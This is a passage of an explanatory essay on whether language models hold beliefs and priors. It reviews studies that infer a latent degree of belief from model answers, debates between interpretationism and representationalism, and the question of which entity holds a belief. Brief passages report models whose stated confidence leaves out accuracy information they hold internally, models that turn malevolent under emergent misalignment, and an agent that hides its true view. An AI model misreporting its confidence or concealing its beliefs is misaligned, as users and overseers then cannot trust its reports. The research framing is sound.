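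The monotonicity results were better. In 9 of the 16 pairings, choices rose strictly with the stated probability. Six others were compatible with choices that never fell as the probability rose, but sometimes stayed the same. Only Llama's choices about fever clearly moved in the wrong direction. No model's choices rose strictly with the probability of diabetes.

A model could fail the sufficiency test even if it had a coherent belief. Suppose it correctly believes that half of its patients have a 0.2 risk of illness and the other half a 0.6 risk, and it diagnoses only the second half. When asked for a patient's probability of illness, it reports the correct figure half the time and 0.4 otherwise. Among the patients for whom it said 0.4, 60 per cent of those it diagnosed are ill, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The diagnosis adds information to the report only because a report of 0.4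 doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

This worry is realistic because the models' reports were noisy. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. They also replaced each stated probability with a calibrated one, and every pairing still failed. Calibration could not have helped with the noise, because giving every patient with a stated probability of 0.4 the same new value does not separate those whose underlying probability is 0.2 from those whose underlying probability is 0.6.

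### One hidden number per case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assume that a model has a single hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case, and that each of its answers reflects z with some noise. If so, an observer who estimates z from some of the answers should be able to predict the rest. Wilder also worked on the study by Yamin and colleagues.

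They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a given player in a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, is a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. For such decisions the researchers assumed

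log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Each prompt has its own α and β. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, a model with a z of 0.2 says "yes" half of the time, and one with a z of 0.4 says it 88 per cent of the time. A larger β brings the model closer to a sharp cut-off. The numerical probability a model states is assumed to equal z on average.

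The researchers estimated α and β from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the chance of correctly ranking two cases in which the model gave different answers, where guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with capability.

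In a harder version, the observer had never seen the model respond to decisions posed that way, to decisions in that domain, or to either. For the most capable models, z still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but predictions for weaker models got considerably worse.

However, a researcher may not need 16 prompts. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the other answers combined, measured as concordance above 0.5. For example, if the other answers together predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone has a concordance of 0.87, the share is 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute.

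### Equivalent decisions in different words

Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three, and all three in a set should have the same answer. In one set, the first version was an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 20 per cent. The second version offered a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. In the third version, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person, which also implies a threshold of 0.2.

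Smolin and Wilder estimated the threshold each model used, the value of z at which it was equally likely to say "yes" or "no". GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to those in the instructions and hardly differed between the three versions. Qwen3 32B's thresholds were further off and Gemma 3 4B's further still, and both models' thresholds depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently.

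Such a model may still have something like a degree of belief, since its answers to all three versions rise with z. But a researcher who inferred that belief directly from the odds in a bet would misjudge it, as with the gain and loss frames earlier. Refusing a bet could also reflect risk aversion, which is why Smolin and Wilder don't call these framing effects irrational.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

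All these prompts told the model to reason before answering, so the belief that z measures might not exist until the model has written something. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without giving a number. They then continued each piece five times and asked for a probability.

About half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from differences in the reasoning the model was continuing. Asking again after the same reasoning doesn't average out its effect, just as repeating a prompt doesn't average out the effect of its wording. A researcher who wants to infer a belief the model holds in general should therefore sample new reasoning each time.

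In a related experiment, the researchers predicted a model's decisions from its probability answers, and vice versa. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both answers came after the same written reasoning. But answers that came after different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value. So part of the belief comes from the model's weights and the case, and part from the particular reasoning the model happened to write.

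Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured a model's beliefs without asking it to state them. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the network's internal activity to decode where the model seemed to believe it was and whether it seemed to believe it had the key. They used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. They could then calculate how much lower each move's expected value was than that of the best move, given the decoded belief.

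This loss averaged 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after reasoning. The decoded belief matched the model's exact position 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13 per cent after. So reasoning seems to have made the model's actions fit its information better without improving the information. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

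These figures depend on the inferred values, which did not predict new moves very well. They predicted 45 per cent of moves correctly after reasoning and 29 per cent before it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from misjudging what the agent wanted.

### How far the two studies agree

Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities always leave out some information about the disease that the action contains. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicts most of what a capable model does. These results are compatible because a number can fail the sufficiency test and still be an excellent predictor. With enough data, the test will detect even a trace of extra information in the action.

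Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the sufficiency test with z in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the actions contained little additional information, averaging less than 5 per cent on their scale. This suggests that noisy reports caused some of the earlier failures. But the two studies used different models, tasks and measures. Smolin and Wilder also estimated z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, so z already contained some of that decision's information.

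Their success is probably easier to achieve than Pal and colleagues' results would suggest, partly because the best models are newer and partly because 12 of the 13 decisions gave the model a threshold, odds or costs and told it to reason first. A model can handle these decisions by estimating a probability and comparing it with the number in the prompt. Deciding whether to call a search tool or give in to a user depends less clearly on probability, and nobody has shown that z would predict those decisions as well.

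High predictability might also come from accuracy, since a model that answers every prompt well will give answers that agree with the evidence and therefore with one another. A similar objection applies to the 2006 experiment on everyday predictions, where the answers about pharaohs were the best evidence because people were consistently wrong about them. A researcher could look for similar cases by testing whether a model's own z predicts its decisions better than another model's z does. If a model overrates one patient's risk, it should also be too willing to bet that the patient is ill.

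A number may also predict actions without being a belief about the outcome. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without reasoning. The models answered questions and stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". On a concordance scale like the one above, stated confidence typically predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.13 for a verbal rating. Calibrated token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

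This could happen simply because the model withholds every answer below some level of stated confidence. To check, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted almost nothing about correctness. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern, with confidence predicting decisions better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is largely a readiness to stand by an answer.

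A sincere but mistaken person's confidence would also predict her actions better than it predicted whether she was right. But the token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the models' reported confidence did, so the models had information about their accuracy that they did not report. In Smolin and Wilder's tasks, adding a second hidden variable did not detectably improve the predictions, which is some evidence that no separate disposition, such as boldness, varied from case to case.

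### From cases to a prior

Both 2026 studies measure a language model's posterior for a particular patient, player or experiment, so a researcher still has to infer the prior from it. Smolin and Wilder's statistical model includes a prior over z, but this prior describes how the language model's beliefs are spread across the cases in the sample. Choosing sicker patients would have changed this distribution without changing the language model.

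One way to get from posteriors to a prior is to average them. Suppose a model thinks that 20 per cent of adults have high blood pressure, and gives kidney disease a probability of 0.40 in those who do and 0.10 in those who don't. If it is coherent, its prior for an adult about whom it knows nothing else is

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16

The weights must be the model's own. In a sample where half the patients have high blood pressure, the average would be 0.25. Yamin and colleagues deliberately chose heart patients whose true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average belief about them would be a poor estimate of any model's prior.

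Even with the right weights, averaging works only if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Yamin and colleagues tested this by asking for the probability of a disease with one detail about the patient left out, the probability given each possible value of that detail, and the probability of each value. The direct answer usually differed from the weighted average, and by substantially more than it did for a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of belief and action did not necessarily do well on this one. A researcher could therefore measure a model's belief about every patient accurately and still get a different prior by averaging those beliefs than by asking the model directly.

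## When a recovered prior counts as a belief

Suppose a researcher has recovered a language model's prior and averaged out the effects of wording, and the prior predicts what the model does next. She might conclude that the model believes what the prior says. Her argument would run as follows:

1. A Bayesian model with this prior fits the agent's behaviour.
2. No rival model fits as well.
3. The same prior predicts the agent's behaviour in new tasks.
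4. Whatever plays this role in an agent's behaviour is one of its beliefs.
5. So the agent holds the prior as a belief.

Experiments can test premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute.

### Fit, rivals and new tasks

Critics of Bayesian models of the mind complain that a flexible enough model fits anything, and this complaint also applies to premise 1. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single hidden number can encode arbitrary behaviour if nothing restricts how the number determines the answers. Suppose a language model answers four questions about a patient with yes, no, yes and yes. We can write these answers as 0.1011, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and predict each answer from its digit. The number predicts all four answers correctly, but it has nothing to do with how ill the patient is.

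Researchers can avoid this by restricting in advance how beliefs can affect answers. Smolin and Wilder require that a higher degree of belief make "yes" more likely on every question. If a language model reliably screens Alice for kidney disease but not Bob, yet reliably bets that Bob has the disease but not that Alice does, then no pair of degrees of belief fits its answers. Its screening decisions imply a stronger belief about Alice, while its bets imply a stronger belief about Bob. Because the restriction rules out some patterns of answers, a good fit is real evidence.

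Premise 2 is harder to establish, because a quite different process may produce the same answers. Smolin and Wilder tried a more flexible link between belief and answer and found no detectable improvement, but this alternative was only a variant of their own model. Some explanations can't be told apart by behaviour at all. For example, a belief that smokers are more likely to be ill can produce the same answers as a mere preference for diagnosing smokers. Yamin and colleagues avoid the problem by counting any such tendency as part of the model's belief. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their data.

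Critics of premise 3 argue that models' humanlike behaviour breaks down when the task changes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this the robustness strategy. These critics could cite the framing effects and inconsistent bets described earlier. Smolin and Wilder reply that people are inconsistent in the same ways, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. The reply works against anyone who demands perfect consistency, but it leaves open how much consistency is enough for belief.

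The best evidence of transfer in language models also concerns beliefs about particular patients, players and experiments, which are posteriors. There is much less evidence that priors transfer.

### What a belief is

Premise 4 comes from interpretationism, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed in different versions. Interpretationists hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best predict its actions, assuming it is rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationists do not require each belief to correspond to a particular state inside the agent. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to ChatGPT and proposed that ChatGPT wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also to achieve whatever goals the prompt sets.

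One worry is that interpretationism attributes beliefs too readily. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that, when it has a map, behaves as if it believed that the flat had a certain shape. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which he defines exactly as interpretationists define beliefs, but without claiming that they are beliefs. Interpretationists can accept that the Roomba has beliefs and say that belief comes in degrees. Dennett was willing to credit even a thermostat with a few very simple beliefs.

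Representationalists reject premise 4. They hold that a belief requires an internal state that carries its content and that the agent uses. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and the model later leaves nuts out of a recipe. An interpretationist may already say that the model believes the user is allergic. A representationalist also wants to find a state in the network that represents the allergy and led the model to leave out the nuts. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

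In the pharaoh example, a student who adds 12.4 years to any reign she hears about will give the same answers as one who has an Erlang prior and reports the median. An interpretationist can attribute the prior to both students on those answers alone, whereas a representationalist will attribute it only to a student with some internal state that represents how long reigns last. More questions would also help here, because the prior gives an answer to what share of pharaohs reigned for over 40 years and the rule "add 12.4" does not.

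Another objection to premise 4 is that developers train language models to predict text, so it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people still keep track of the truth about many things because it helps them reproduce. A language model might also keep track of the truth because it helps with prediction. This shows only that language models could have beliefs.

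A researcher can also use a recovered prior without calling it a belief. Cheng and colleagues treat the language model as if it first drew a "bias state" at random and then gave an answer that depended on it, but they do not assume that the model works this way or reasons by Bayes' rule. On this view, the prior summarises the model's answers, much as an average of 1.7 children per family summarises a population in which no family has 1.7 children.

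But Cheng and colleagues also say that their method helps to explain why models give biased answers, and a summary can't do that. If 60 per cent of a model's answers fit a stereotype, saying that the model has a 60 per cent tendency to give such answers doesn't explain why. To explain the bias, they would need evidence that something in the network corresponds to the prior, or at least that the prior predicts behaviour they did not use to estimate it.

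### Four standards for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is like a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled questions on which the model should have true beliefs |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, covers combinations of sentences, and survives rewording |
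| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output |

They argue that no single standard is enough. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40 to 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. The probe had detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

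Coherence alone is also too weak a test of belief. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe could have opposite values for a sentence and its negation, and so look like the model's own belief. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that a model could represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences about the same cities.

Researchers test whether a state is used by altering it and checking whether the output changes as it should. If they flip a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain. The earlier experiment on flight recommendations was such a test, because researchers overwrote the activity that encoded a user's tastes.

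A recovered prior doesn't automatically meet these standards, even coherence, which looks the easiest. Its probabilities add up to 1 because the researcher's formula makes them, so this doesn't show that the model is coherent. The researcher has to test that on the model's own answers, as in the Dutch-book experiment. A false prior can still be a belief. Researchers use accuracy on settled questions to validate a method of reading beliefs, and can then use the method to find mistaken ones, such as stereotypes.

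Updating by Bayes' rule is not among the standards, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether it should be. A model that updates badly might therefore still have beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models. They note that models can't collect winnings from a bet, may have no preferences, and do little except produce text. The last reason is weaker for a model that acts through a larger system. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) similarly finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which is entirely passive. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers build the model into systems that do more.

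### The same dispute about people

Researchers can't settle the matter by pointing to human priors, whose status is also disputed. *Bayes in the Brain* (Colombo and Seriès, 2012) argues that researchers should for now treat Bayesian models of perception as tools for predicting and organising data, because people may judge as a Bayesian would without their brains carrying out Bayesian inference. Colombo and Seriès would take the models more literally if the models also made good predictions about the underlying mechanisms.

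The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends the realist view that people have mental states that assign probabilities, and that Bayesian models succeed because they describe these states approximately correctly. The states need not be conscious, and the brain need not store them as lists of numbers.

If a prior is real, changing it should change every judgement that depends on it. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst reported such an effect in 2004. When people judge from shading whether a shape bulges outwards or inwards, they usually assume that the light comes from above. The researchers let people touch the shapes, and arranged what they felt so that it implied light from a somewhat different direction. People's visual judgements shifted to match, and the shift carried over to a different task. This is hard to explain if people have a separate habit for each task. It still doesn't prove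 that the brain holds a probability distribution, since a single stored "usual direction of light" might have the same effect.

Researchers could try the same on a language model by training it on one task that depends on a prior and testing it on another that depends on the same prior. If its answers on both tasks shifted together, that would be better evidence for premise 3 than a good fit to either task.

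### Hard cases

Interpretationists don't have to conclude from the coin chains that ended at all heads or all tails that the model believes in two-headed coins, because they can consider its other behaviour too. A researcher could offer the model a ticket that pays £1 if ten flips of an unfamiliar coin all land the same way. An agent with the U-shaped prior used earlier (a = b = 0.1) should value the ticket at about 77 pence, one with a flat prior at 18 pence, and one that is sure the coin is fair at only a fifth of a penny. If the model won't pay anything like 77 pence, interpretationists and representationalists can agree that the chains were misleading evidence of its prior.

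Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about a lookup table. Imagine someone has written down what a weather forecaster would say at every point in every possible conversation, and a machine looks up the right entry. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine like this in 1981. A researcher who questioned the machine would recover the forecaster's prior, and that prior would pass every test of transfer. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about how it works inside. A representationalist can say it has none, because its answers about umbrellas, picnics and bets do not depend on any shared state, so changing one entry changes only one answer.

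No language model can be a table of this sort. With only ten possible remarks at each turn, conversations of up to 20 turns would need more than 10²⁰ entries, far more than any network has weights. A model must therefore compute many of its answers from shared parts, though these need not include beliefs. The case is still a useful warning, because the recovered prior was the forecaster's belief, not the table's. Likewise, a prior recovered from a model that has learned to imitate someone else's answers may be that person's belief.

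An agent that hides its view raises the opposite problem. A gambler who privately gives a horse a 60 per cent chance may bet for weeks as if the chance were 30 per cent, to keep the odds long until she places one large bet. A researcher who infers her belief from the small bets will get 30 per cent. An interpretationist can still say she believes 60 per cent, because what she would do on the day of the large bet counts too. But if an agent would keep up the pretence in every situation, an interpretationist has no grounds for calling it a pretence. A representationalist could still look for a hidden state that stands for 60 per cent. That state might be hard to recognise from its effects, since, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker.

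Playing a character is a more common case for language models. Congdon objects that if a single prompt to act as a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs, calling them psychological states is not very useful. But an actor who plays a villain also says things she doesn't believe, so it matters how much the prompt changes besides what the model says.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews work suggesting that models' internal representations of what is true change more in some cases than in others. They stayed largely intact when researchers had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. The change was broader in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave malevolently on unrelated subjects. A prior recovered from the answers of a model playing Darwin might therefore describe only what the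 model takes Darwin to have believed, whereas a model with emergent misalignment may be using the new prior itself.

### Whose belief it would be

If a model's answers can change so much with the character it plays, we also need to ask what holds the belief. Philosophers have proposed several candidates.

| Candidate | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | They are the same in every conversation | They produce very different behaviour in different conversations |
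| The whole conversation, even if the provider switches models partway | It lasts as long as the user's exchange does | Only the text passes from one model to the next |
| One model's part of a conversation | Internal states carry over from token to token | Its character can change partway through |
| One character within one conversation | Its values and beliefs are fairly coherent | It may begin with access to another character's memories |
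| One character across all of a model's conversations | The same mechanisms produce it each time | Separate conversations share no memories |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the whole conversation, which he calls a thread. He rejects the weights partly because they are abstract and do not change during a conversation. He also rejects the hardware, since different machines may handle successive replies.

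Beckmann and Butlin think one model's part of a conversation is a better candidate than a thread. As a model processes text, it stores internal results for each token and uses them later. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to rhyme with "grab it" and represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line. If a provider switched models in the middle of that line, the new model would receive only the words, without the plan. It would have to process the text again and might end the line with "habit".

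Beckmann and Butlin also take the two character-based candidates seriously, and ran a small experiment on how a character persists. They took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited the model's stored results for its own earlier replies, moving them towards its usual assistant character without changing the visible text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. So part of what keeps a character going is in the stored results. Beckmann and Butlin describe this as preliminary, and they do not choose between the three candidates they think strongest.

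Keeling and Street (2026) defend the claim that characters have minds by appealing to Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", meaning a pattern we can't ignore without making worse predictions. On this view, a character could have beliefs of its own even if it exists only while a model is playing it.

A posterior is most naturally attributed to a conversation, or to a character within it, because the evidence arrives there. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment supports this, since the probabilities the model stated depended partly on the reasoning it had just written. But a prior has to come from something that exists before the evidence, which for a language model means the weights and the opening prompt.

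If each conversation is a separate believer, an iterated learning chain of 12 steps passes through 12 believers, like a family of human learners, because every step starts a new conversation. These believers have the same weights and instructions, so they should normally start with the same prior. But if some conversations slip into a different character with a different prior, the chain passes through a mixed population.

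A researcher could test how much this matters by recovering the prior under system prompts that set up different characters, using several versions of each prompt to control for incidental effects of wording. If the prior hardly changes, she has reason to attribute it to the weights. If it changes with the character, and each character's prior predicts that character's bets and decisions better than the other priors do, it is better attributed to the character.
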